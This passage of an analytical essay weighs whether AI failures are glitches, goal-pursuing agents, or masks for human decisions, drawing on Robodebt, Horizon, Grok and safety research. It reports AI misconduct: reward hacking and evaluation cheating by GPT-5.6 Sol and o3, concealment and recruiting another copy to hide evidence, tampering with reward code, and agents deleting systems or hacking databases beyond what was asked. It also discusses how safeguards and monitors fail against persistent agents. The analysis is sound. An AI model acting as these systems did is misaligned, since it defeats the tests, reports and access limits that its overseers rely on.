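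Speed makes any flaw worse. An official who handled ten cases a day would need about eight years to send the notices that Robodebt sent in a week, which would leave time in which somebody might win an appeal. Danzig observes that the controls on markets and bureaucracies developed over centuries, and that there will be much less time to develop controls on machines. He suggests controlling machines as organisations control junior officials, with probation, supervision, audits and gradually wider duties. This is better than one test before release, but it assumes that behaviour on probation predicts behaviour afterwards. An audit may also be out of date before it ends if the developer has replaced the model.

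### Corporations as a model for AI

Some writers compare AI with whole organisations instead of the clerks in them. Slee (2023), in *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?*, likens AI to a corporation or an ant colony, which can act without a central decision-maker. A corporation can own things and commit crimes, and its actions don't simply reflect what its members want. Slee thinks people are misled because corporations and chatbots both use words, which suggest a speaker with steady opinions. If he is right, asking what an AI "really" wanted when it did harm may make as little sense as asking what an ant colony thinks.

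Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of very capable AI, considers corporations a poor model for such systems. Corporations do far better than individuals at work that people can divide up, which is how Boeing can design an aircraft that no single engineer could. But on a problem that people cannot divide up, an organisation does little better than its best member. In 2010, a large company could have hired a strong player of the board game Go, but it could hardly have beaten the world champion by adding staff. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov defeated a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. An AI could be better than every human at this kind of problem, as Go programs later became. Corporations also consist of people, who bring ordinary human values to their work.

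His argument limits what we can learn about future AI from the history of regulating companies. It does little to weaken the comparison with Robodebt, because a system can send out 20,000 wrong notices a week without being more intelligent than people. Most of the failures in this section came from systems less capable than the people they harmed.

The philosopher Christian List finds the comparison more useful for questions of responsibility. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he argues that corporations and some AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the social world. The law already holds corporations responsible, as well as their employees, so being responsible doesn't require being human. List tentatively concludes that an AI system could also be responsible if it met certain conditions, including being able to make moral judgements and act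 on them. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems meet such conditions or an arrangement makes someone else liable. This would prevent what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

Holding a corporation responsible works partly because it has money to lose and because the loss affects its directors and shareholders, who can change how it behaves. An AI agent has no money unless somebody provides it, so a fine would fall on whoever did. For present systems, List's liability transfer is therefore the more practical of his two conditions. It also requires someone to decide, before the system goes into use, who will pay, a decision that an accountability sink allows everybody to avoid.

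## The view that some AI failures are the acts of an agent pursuing a goal

Robodebt stopped producing false debts once the government stopped averaging incomes, and a burst hose stops flooding the kitchen once someone turns off the tap. Some AI researchers think that a system trained to reach goals may instead find another way to reach them when people block the first. If working around obstacles gets results, training may make the system good at it, even when people put the obstacles there on purpose.

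The careful version of this view holds that in some, but not all, AI failures, nothing has broken. The system is good at getting a result, but the result, or the way it got there, is not what people wanted. The view doesn't require that AI systems be conscious or wish anyone ill. While a more reliable pump causes less flooding, an AI system that gets better at producing the wrong result may do more damage.

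### Predicting behaviour from goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when it makes sense to talk about a machine's goals. He described three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, people use the laws of nature and the thing's material state. From the *design stance*, they assume it will do what its makers built it to do, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. From the *intentional stance*, they treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals, and expect it to do what such an agent ought to do.

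Someone playing against a chess program uses the intentional stance. She attacks its queen and expects the program to move or protect the queen, because it is trying to win. Tracing the program's calculations would give a more exact prediction but would take far longer than the game. Her method works whether or not the program has experiences. Dennett also held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and goals, but one can use the method without accepting that.

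The method is easy to overuse. One can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but the design stance predicts its behavior just as well. A better test is to see what happens when something blocks the usual route. Water may leak through cracks in a dam, but it only moves downhill. A dog that sees food through a fence may run away from the food to reach a gate, and an observer who knows that the dog wants the food can predict this even if the dog has never done it before.

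If a wrong setting fully explains the AWS interruption, correcting the setting is enough to fix the problem. But if Kiro's choice came from a tendency to finish the task by whatever means were available, blocking the delete command would probably lead the agent to try something else, perhaps something equally drastic. An experiment could in principle decide between the two explanations, because they predict different behavior.

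### "Grown, not crafted"

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI system might have goals that nobody gave it. They say developers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them, running the training without designing what it produces. Training keeps whatever works, and on hard tasks that includes persisting, planning and getting around obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect training to produce systems that behave as if they want things.

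They also expect those wants to differ from what the developers intended. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness, and they now make sweeteners with no calories. An AI system might similarly come to pursue something that was only correlated with success during training. The agent that ran to the coin's old position is a small example.

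AI researchers largely agree that nobody designs the weights, but that doesn't settle what goals a model will develop. Something grown can still turn out as intended, as when farmers fairly reliably get wheat from wheat seed. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at a wide range of tasks. They consider it very likely that more capable models will plan ahead, and they think training will probably reward some unwanted goals. They are least sure whether models will learn long-term unwanted goals. They had seen no example of this by 2025 and rated it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model and its surroundings.

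### How training rewards the wrong thing

Reward hacking, which the boat-racing system showed in a simple form, is the best-documented route to an unwanted goal. Suppose a company wants a model that writes working programs. It can't pay engineers to read every program, so it runs ten automatic tests and uses the share that a program passes as the reward. The model writes four programs for one task. Three are honest attempts that pass six tests each. The fourth solves nothing, but it contains stored answers to the ten tests and passes them all. The average reward is

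(0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1.0) ÷ 4 = 0.7.

Training compares each attempt's score with the average. The honest programs score 0.1 below average, so training makes the model less likely to write programs like them. The fake one scores 0.3 above average, so the model writes more fakes in the next round. Nobody told the model to cheat, and the training program has no bug. If the company then tests the model on tasks where stored answers don't help, it may find that the model has become worse at programming even though its reward rose.

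Someone who holds the bug view can rightly reply that the tests were at fault and that the company should write better ones, which may be enough for this one case. The agent view also predicts that training will tend to produce models that exploit whatever weakness the new tests have. Shah and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers trained models in settings that rewarded minor tricks, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change how it calculated their reward.

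Developers can make reward hacking rarer by limiting how widely a model explores during training, since it can't learn a trick it never tries. But Shah and colleagues point out that this also keeps the model from finding some creative solutions the developers would have liked.

### One model, three scores

In June 2026 reward hacking, or something very like it, spoiled an attempt by METR, a nonprofit research group, to measure the ability of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR gives each model a set of software tasks and estimates its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that there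 are over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

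| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, and the lowest is about a day and a half. METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the enormous range in the middle row. METR judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

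Whether a run failed depends on whose purpose it is judged by. METR wanted to know whether the model could solve the problem, so a run that found the answer in a hidden file failed by that standard, but it succeeded judged only by what the automatic scoring rewards. This doesn't happen with a broken part, since a car with a snapped axle fails by the standards of its driver, its maker and the race officials.

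METR's usual practice seems the most sensible of the three, but counting a run as a failure because the model took a short cut can make the model look less capable than it is, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR also thinks that the cheating rate can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, as well as on the model. Readers have to take some of the evaluation on trust, because OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions.

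### When safeguards stop multiplying

A system that works around obstacles also undermines some standard calculations in safety engineering. Suppose a company checks an agent's actions with an automatic filter, a second AI model and a human reviewer, and that each of them misses one harmful action in a hundred. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same action with a probability of

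1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

If one harmful action in a thousand looks so routine that it gets past all three checks, the overall miss rate is at least 1 in 1,000, a thousand times worse than the company believes. If the same circumstance causes every miss, the rate is 1 in 100, and the second and third checks catch nothing that the first one missed.

Ordinary machines have this problem too, as the two pumps on one power cable showed, but they don't learn to exploit a shared weakness. If an AI system gets better results whenever its actions pass the checks, training will favour such actions, and the one in a thousand that passes may become common. Shah and colleagues therefore warn against using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, because the system may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. They also warn that an AI system used as a monitor may itself be misaligned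 and choose not to report what it detects.

Repeated attempts cause a separate difficulty. A barrier that stops 99.9% of approaches is very safe against someone who tries ten different ones and gives up, since he has about a 1% chance of getting through. Against 1,000 different and independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, just as it was for an accident among a thousand separate installations, but here a single persistent agent could make all thousand tries. The figure depends on the tries being different, because an agent that repeats one failed approach will never get through. An agent that learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts.

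The two problems make each other worse. If three independent checks had a combined miss rate of one in a million, a thousand tries would have only a 0.1% chance of causing a breach. With the shared weakness, the chance is at least 63%.

Engineers can counter persistence by counting attempts and stopping them after a set number. A cash machine keeps the card after a few wrong PINs. Similarly, if a barrier stops 99.9% of attempts, a company that shuts an agent down after ten refused actions reduces the chance of a breach to about 1%. Shah and colleagues recommend this general approach. They would treat a powerful model like an employee who might be disloyal, limiting its access, logging its actions and setting alarms for unusual behaviour. Such measures work only if somebody acts on the alarms in time, which became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face,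 a company that hosts AI models.

### What a system "knows"

Shah and colleagues divide AI risks into four areas by what causes the harm, because the cause determines which defences make sense.

| Risk area | What happens | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the system cause harm | The user is an adversary | A hacker gets help with attacking a power station |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | An assistant gives a convincing answer that it knows is wrong |
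| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | The world is complex | An agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many parties together cause a harm that no single one could have prevented by acting differently | Incentives and culture | Competing companies all cut back on testing to keep up with each other |

The areas can overlap, and they don't cover everything. The distinction between misalignment and mistakes matters most for comparing AI with machines. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to deal with most AI mistakes about as well as it deals with human ones. They also list better AI capabilities as a remedy for mistakes, but count growing capability among the things that could make misalignment dangerous.

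They are optimistic about mistakes partly because they are concerned only with harm to humanity as a whole. They say that a self-driving car crash wouldn't qualify, so the plan doesn't cover the death in Tempe.

Whether a harmful output counts as misalignment or as a mistake then depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues define by the reasons for the output. An *intrinsic reason* is one that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training. An *extrinsic reason* lies in surroundings that the system has no information about. If an AI jokes about death to someone who is at a funeral and hasn't mentioned it, the harm has an extrinsic reason, and the joke is a mistake. If the system's internal activity shows that it had registered the funeral, the same joke counts as misalignment, even if the system could not have explained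 this in words.

This definition is precise enough to use, but it covers much more than the ordinary meaning of "knowingly". Shah and colleagues count a model as misaligned if a learned bias leads it to reject loan applicants from minority groups, though few people would call such a model an adversary. GPT-4o's flattery would also qualify, because the reason for it lay in its training. So classing an AI failure as misalignment in this sense doesn't imply that the system was pursuing a goal, let alone hiding one.

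Other classifications divide the risks differently. Bengio and colleagues list loss of control over AI as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Grey and Segerie sort risks by who is mainly responsible, and assign misalignment to the AI systems. They treat accidents as a factor that worsens every kind of risk.

In the AWS case, an investigator using DeepMind's test would ask whether Kiro had information that customers depended on the environment. If it didn't, the deletion was a mistake, and giving the agent that information might prevent another. If it had the information and deleted the environment anyway, more information won't help. The published accounts don't include what information Kiro had.

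Investigators can look for such evidence in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, or train a separate tool to detect what a model's internal activity represents. Neither method is dependable yet, because the written reasoning may not match what produced the answer, and Shah and colleagues described research on models' internals as too immature in 2025 to show whether a model was being honest.

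A drop in observed misbehaviour can be less reassuring in an AI model than a drop in faults is in a repaired machine. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and took some comfort from this because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR said it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. One incident that OpenAI reported to METR involved an attempt to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use than it was before.

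METR's reasoning is sound, but if bad behaviour is evidence of misalignment and good behaviour may be evidence of hidden misalignment, no behaviour counts against the agent view. Anyone who holds that view should say in advance what would change their mind. METR names one requirement, much deeper access to companies' internal systems than outside testers normally get.

### The lesson of the ape-language studies

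The most thorough criticism of the agent view concerns *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They wrote the paper at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and say they take those risks seriously.

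A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a sign of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could use language, so he recorded every session and analysed the recordings statistically. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, in no particular order, begging for an orange. These results led funders to abandon the field.

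Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying scheming rely on anecdotes, often lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describe their results in language that assumes the model has a mind. In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 claimed to be blind to trick a worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it rarely mention that a researcher had suggested hiring the worker and had browsed the web on the model's behalf. In a study where a model blackmailed an employee, the researchers had written the scenario so that the model had no other way to reach its goal.

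In some experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to solve as many problems as possible and to let itself be shut down, and report that it sometimes resists the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also informed that another is better. If the model wavers just as much, the conflict between instructions, rather than a goal of survival, may explain the original result. This is a good test and would be inexpensive to run.

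Summerfield and colleagues regard the intentional stance as a source of error, because people readily see beliefs and desires in anything that behaves a little like a person. They compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. The comparison is a useful warning against judging a model's character from one performance. It is less reassuring about agents with real permissions, because an agent that is playing a part can still delete a database.

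Summerfield and colleagues' own example of Nim also supports a modest version of the agent view. The simpler explanation of Nim's signing is that he had learned to keep signing until somebody gave him the orange, which they say is very similar to reward hacking. This explains his behaviour by something he was trying to get, so Terrace's work counts against the claim that Nim had language but not against the claim that he had a goal. Similarly, most of their criticisms weaken the claim that AI systems scheme, which involves secrecy and strategy, more than the claim that these systems find unwanted ways to reach a result.

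Summerfield and colleagues accept some evidence of the second kind. When researchers had models play chess against a very strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues think the researchers' claim that o3 often hacks the game is warranted. They are more doubtful about the other model, DeepSeek R1, for which the figure was 8%, and object that the study's definition of hacking could include an ordinary bad move. METR's definition of cheating avoids this problem fairly well because it refers to what the model did, not what it believed.

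There are replies to the other criticisms too. Controls matter a great deal for finding out how often or why a model misbehaves. They matter less for testing a company's claim that its model never does something, because a single clear counterexample refutes it. Excessive caution has also misled scientists. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how mid-century researchers avoided explaining animal behaviour by beliefs or intentions, partly for fear of treating animals like people. Later work found complex thinking in apes, crows and octopuses. This doesn't show that AI systems have minds, but it means refusing to use mental terms is not automatically the safer error.

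### Do AI systems have goals of their own?

Other sceptics object to the word "goal". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after reading each other's reasons. One of the 24 risks was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. An AI-written summary of the comments quoted one expert who blamed the harm on "human values imprinted into the model" and denied that AI has goals of its own. Another expert, writing about a different risk, blamed people for using AI in the wrong ways and relying on it too much, rather than misaligned AI.

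One participant answered the first objection with the case of a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database. The agent had presumably made a checklist for a larger job a person had given it, and deleting the table was a step on the list. The participant considered that step a goal of the agent's that conflicted with a human goal, even if the agent didn't form it as a person would.

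This answer counters the claim that AI systems can't pursue anything, but it doesn't show that they have goals of their own. The agent took its main goal from a person, and its sub-goal would have disappeared when the job was finished. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about goals that a system carries from one job to the next. We can't tell from a single deleted table which kind of goal was involved. A tendency to err in the same direction across many different tasks would be better evidence of a lasting goal, and researchers have begun to measure this.

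Many experts in the survey take the stronger possibility seriously. On average, those who rated misalignment gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes, and 9% with practical, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe means, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so people who already worry about misalignment may be overrepresented. One expert expected a growing number of narrow systems by 2030, each pursuing something like profit or users' attention and doing smaller amounts of damage along the way, rather than a single rebellious superintelligence.

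## The view that talk of glitches and rogue agents hides human decisions

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have goals of their own, but some critics think both sides understate human responsibility. Calling an AI failure a glitch makes it sound like bad luck, and calling it the work of a rogue agent blames the software. Both descriptions leave out the engineers and managers who made the important decisions.

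### Bugs, errors and glitches

The complaint is older than modern AI. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), Edsger Dijkstra advised programmers to call a bug an error. The word "bug" suggests a creature that crept into the program while the programmer was looking elsewhere, which hides the fact that the programmer made the error. (Avižienis and colleagues would call it a fault.) Dijkstra also thought that people who considered a program with only one bug almost correct would consider it wrong once the bug was called an error.

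He also objected to describing programs as if they were people. He had come across descriptions of programs "wanting things, knowing things, expecting things", and thought they caused avoidable confusion every time. He suggested that universities fine anyone who talked this way, a quarter for undergraduates and five dollars for faculty members.

Dijkstra's advice works well for GPT-2's flipped sign, which came from a particular edit to the code. It is harder to apply to a trained model. He wanted programmers to prove that a program meets a precise specification, but nobody can write such a specification for a helpful chatbot, and its weights come from training rather than from a programmer. People still make errors when they build a chatbot, but these are mostly errors of judgement, such as rewarding the wrong thing or releasing a model too early. Calling them errors doesn't establish who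 made them or whether that person should have known better.

"Glitch" is milder than "bug" and suggests a problem that will soon pass. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin discusses the word in *Race After Technology* (2019), using the example of a navigation app that read Malcolm X Boulevard aloud as "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". She argues that such slips, which most people would call stray faults, are evidence of how people built the system and whom they had in mind. The journalist Meredith Broussard makes a similar argument in *More than a Glitch* (2023). In her view, calling racial or gender bias a glitch implies that the technology is basically sound and that somebody will soon patch it.

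The American healthcare model that underestimated Black patients' needs is good evidence for this view. Its results were consistently skewed because its developers had chosen past costs as the measure of illness. The misread street name is weaker evidence, because reading X as "ten" is a sensible rule for the names of kings and popes. Critics can fairly say that either nobody tested the rule on a well-known street or somebody did and accepted the result.

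### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that as computers took over more work, fewer people would step forward to answer for harm. She described four barriers to accountability. On the account of blame she uses, people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it through faulty action. The barriers make it harder to establish the cause or the fault, or let people at fault avoid answering for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her list to machine learning.

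| Barrier | An example from ordinary software | An example from machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several teams and suppliers write parts of one program | A company adapts a model that another company trained |
| Bugs | Programmers call their mistakes inevitable | Developers call wrong answers a normal part of statistics |
| Blaming the computer | A bank clerk says that the computer refused the loan | A company says that its agent decided to delete the data |
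| Ownership without liability | A licence protects the maker's rights and disclaims any damage | A developer cites trade secrets to keep auditors out |

A calculation shows how developers can use two of these barriers together. Suppose that a system for detecting skin cancer is right 94% of the time. Over 10,000 scans, it will get about

10,000 × 0.06 = 600

wrong. If a patient whose cancer it missed complains, the developer can call her case a bug. If she answers that a bug is somebody's mistake, the developer can say that the system is working exactly as promised, because it promised no more than 94%. Cooper and colleagues point out that a developer could go back and forth between these two replies to avoid answering for anything. They also observe that people often treat an error rate as a fixed property of a system when it results from human decisions. In this case, somebody decided that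 94% was good enough for patients.

That decision may have been right. If doctors who look at the same scans get 900 wrong, the system makes 300 fewer mistakes, and the patient whose scan it misread was unlucky rather than wronged. But to use this defence, the developer has to admit that it made a decision and give its reasons.

What people accept as inevitable can also change. Cooper and colleagues note that many computer scientists traced unfair discrimination to biased data and developed training methods to reduce it, although they could have dismissed it as a bug or as a built-in property of machine learning.

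Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology found a related problem in the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. The report warned that malfunctions such as unreliability, bias and loss of control could cause serious harm "even when users have no intention to cause harm". In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) asks whose intentions matter. A layman who follows a chatbot's bad advice means no harm and probably can't detect the fault. But once developers know that their systems malfunction in a certain way, they can foresee the resulting harm, and Dobbe thinks they should be responsible for preventing it. He worries that focusing on users' intentions will shift that responsibility to users and make them moral crumple zones.

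Dobbe is right that calling a harm "unintended" does very little to settle who is to blame. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't intend to hit a child, but people blame him because he could foresee the danger. The objection is weaker against the report's classification, which uses "malfunction" to separate these harms from deliberate misuse, since developers usually don't intend them. It is clearer to ask separately what people intended and what they could have foreseen, as Scott and Yampolskiy do when they grade some failures as negligent.

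Developers also can't excuse a harm merely by showing that some errors are unavoidable. Dobbe gives the example of aviation, where weather forecasts are sometimes wrong but flying is safe because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather. Similarly, a company that knows its model will make mistakes can design the rest of the system to cope with them, or not use the model for that task.

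### Two company explanations

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Four days later xAI apologised. It said the root cause was an update to a "code path upstream" of the bot, which was independent of the underlying language model. According to xAI, the update was active for 16 hours, and outdated code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones.

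The company also published the lines it held responsible, so outsiders could judge its explanation. The lines were instructions in English that told Grok, among other things, to tell it like it is, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

The explanation may be accurate, but attributing the posts to "an update" leaves out the people involved. Somebody wrote those instructions, somebody brought them back, and nobody ran a test that would have stopped them. The day before the posts, The Verge had also reported that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. So at least some of the push towards provocation was deliberate policy.

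The model itself probably played a part too. A person whose boss tells him to be blunt and match the tone of a conversation doesn't usually start praising Hitler. The instructions seem to have triggered the behaviour, but how a model responds to instructions depends on its weights. Giving the same instructions and posts to several companies' models would show how much xAI's model contributed.

Meta explained an incident in March 2026 by pointing to a person. According to Futurism's summary of reports from The Information and The Verge, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. Another employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident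 its second-highest severity rating.

A spokesperson told The Verge that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The employee knew that the answer came from a bot. The spokesperson said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or made other checks.

That is probably true, but the incident also wouldn't have happened if the agent had waited for approval before posting, or if one employee's change could not have exposed so much data. The spokesperson mentioned only the engineer. A label saying that advice comes from a bot is of limited use, because people who need advice are often in a poor position to check it. Cooper and colleagues call this kind of explanation "the human user as scapegoat". It still names a person, but that person may be a moral crumple zone. Amazon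 gave a similar explanation when it cited user error after the AWS interruption.

### Denying a real bug

The British Post Office went much further in blaming users. From 1999 it kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch, and it often prosecuted. Many of these shortfalls were software errors rather than missing money. Over roughly 16 years, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting.

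The Post Office told sub-postmasters who asked for help that nobody else was having trouble. For years it denied that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, although they could. In 2010 staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that if branches learned about it widely, they might lose confidence in Horizon, and that publicity might affect court cases. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. In 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was not "remotely robust", and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions.

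Someone can make this mistake even in good faith. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 12,000 branches. Each year the software creates a false shortfall in one branch in 1,000, and one sub-postmaster in 1,000 steals. That makes 12 false shortfalls and 12 real ones. The software gets 99.9% of the branches right, but half of the sub-postmasters with an unexplained shortfall are innocent. A court that considers only the 99.9% figure will convict innocent people with great confidence.

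Horizon shows the limits of Dijkstra's advice. He disliked the word "bug" because it hides the programmer's responsibility, but the sub-postmasters needed somebody to admit that the software had bugs. People's decisions did cause the harm, including decisions to keep quiet about the faults, but investigators had to accept that the software was faulty before they could find those decisions. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask for the records before they accept a claim by Meta or Amazon that a user was to blame.

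### Tools that did as they were told

After AI agents got into corporate and government data without permission during tests, the press and some companies called them rogue. On 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, said he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own".

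The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports FTC chair Ferguson's argument that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He said AI companies had sometimes described their systems as beyond human control, but audit trails later showed that the systems were following instructions. He suggested that the developers who gave those instructions would be liable, and thought existing legal powers could deal with this, such as the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches.

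Two days later, the journalist Higgins (2026) made a similar case in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, which discusses incidents in which OpenAI's agents accessed outside databases, including Australian and US government ones. He says a rogue agent would have to decide independently to do something forbidden, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have forbidden this access. The company could have told its agents not to access private servers. Since it didn't, Higgins suspects it wanted to see whether they would.

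Some security specialists agree. In TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable says that "rogue" agents have no free will or malice. In his view, an agent that behaves unpredictably is nearly always doing what its developers optimised it to do, but by a route they "failed to anticipate". He fears that the word "rogue" gives companies a scapegoat and distracts them from practical controls.

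These critics agree about blame but describe the agents' conduct differently. Ferguson thinks the agents did as they were told, Higgins thinks nobody had told them not to do what they did, and Montel thinks they did what their training had optimised them to do. For example, a model that passes automatic tests by storing the answers has done what it was optimised to do, but it hasn't followed the instructions of a customer who asked for a working program.

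The main reply to Ferguson is that the person who sets a goal may not have chosen the means. If a woman asks a taxi driver to get her to the airport by nine and he drives along the pavement, the driver chose that route. According to a New York Times report that Higgins quotes, OpenAI's systems had fairly mundane instructions to collect data and resorted to hacking when websites made this difficult. Higgins grants that OpenAI didn't predict the hacking. An audit trail of such a case could show an instruction to gather data, followed by steps that nobody had requested. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer with blaming the bullet in a shooting, but a bullet goes where somebody aims it, whereas the systems in the report switched methods when they met an obstacle.

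Forbidding agents to hack is sensible, but it solves less of the problem than Higgins suggests. Nobody can list every unacceptable method in advance, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain in their work on incomplete contracts, and models don't always obey the list, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests showed. Montel himself advises companies never to assume that a model will follow instructions to stay away from external networks or sensitive files, which fits poorly with the view that models are tools that do as they are told.

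His remedies are much like those that Shah and colleagues propose for a possibly disloyal AI system. He recommends isolated environments, read-only access by default, human approval for destructive actions, and monitoring that cuts off an agent that behaves oddly. A company can therefore reject the word "rogue" and still prepare for agents that find ways around its rules.

A company is still responsible when its agent chose the means, just as a dog's owner still has to apologise when the dog takes a roast. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term *agentic tool* for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, but whose objectives and limits still depend on human design and use. The term is clumsy, but it allows for an agent's choice of means without implying that the agent has human motives or moral responsibility.

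Calling AI a tool can also protect its developer. If a man hits his neighbour with a hammer, people blame him and not the company that made the hammer. This made little difference in the incidents Ferguson discussed, because the developers were running the agents themselves, but it would matter a great deal to a small firm that bought an agent, gave it a task and lost its database. In such cases, Montel holds the developer responsible for the model's basic safety and the buyer responsible for the permissions it grants. But he also says that accountability "always lands on the human administrators who configured its permissions", which would favour developers.

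### Does the wording change whom people blame?

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, using the example of a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy*. The auction house Christie's sold it for $432,500 in 2018 and announced that an algorithm had created it. A Paris collective had selected, printed and sold the picture, apparently using code from a teenager named Robbie Barrat, who received none of the money.

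In the main experiment, participants read about the making of a similar artwork. One version described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other described it as an artist. Participants rated how responsible each party was for the result and divided a reward or a fine among the people involved.

Those who read the agent version held the AI more responsible and the artist who used it less responsible. But they also assigned more responsibility to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. They divided the money in the same pattern. The wording made no clear difference for the curator who chose the picture or for the people whose work the AI had learned from.

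The agent version moved some responsibility from the person who used the system to the person who built it. Critics of the word "rogue" would probably have expected it to reduce everyone's responsibility. If the result carries over to AI failures, a developer whose customer has an accident will be blamed less when people call its product a tool. It's unclear what the result implies for tests in which one company is both builder and user.

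There are reasons to be cautious about applying Epstein and colleagues' finding. The agent version changed both what the AI did and the words used to describe it, so the study can't show which change mattered. The participants came from a single online platform, and people may judge a data breach differently from a portrait.

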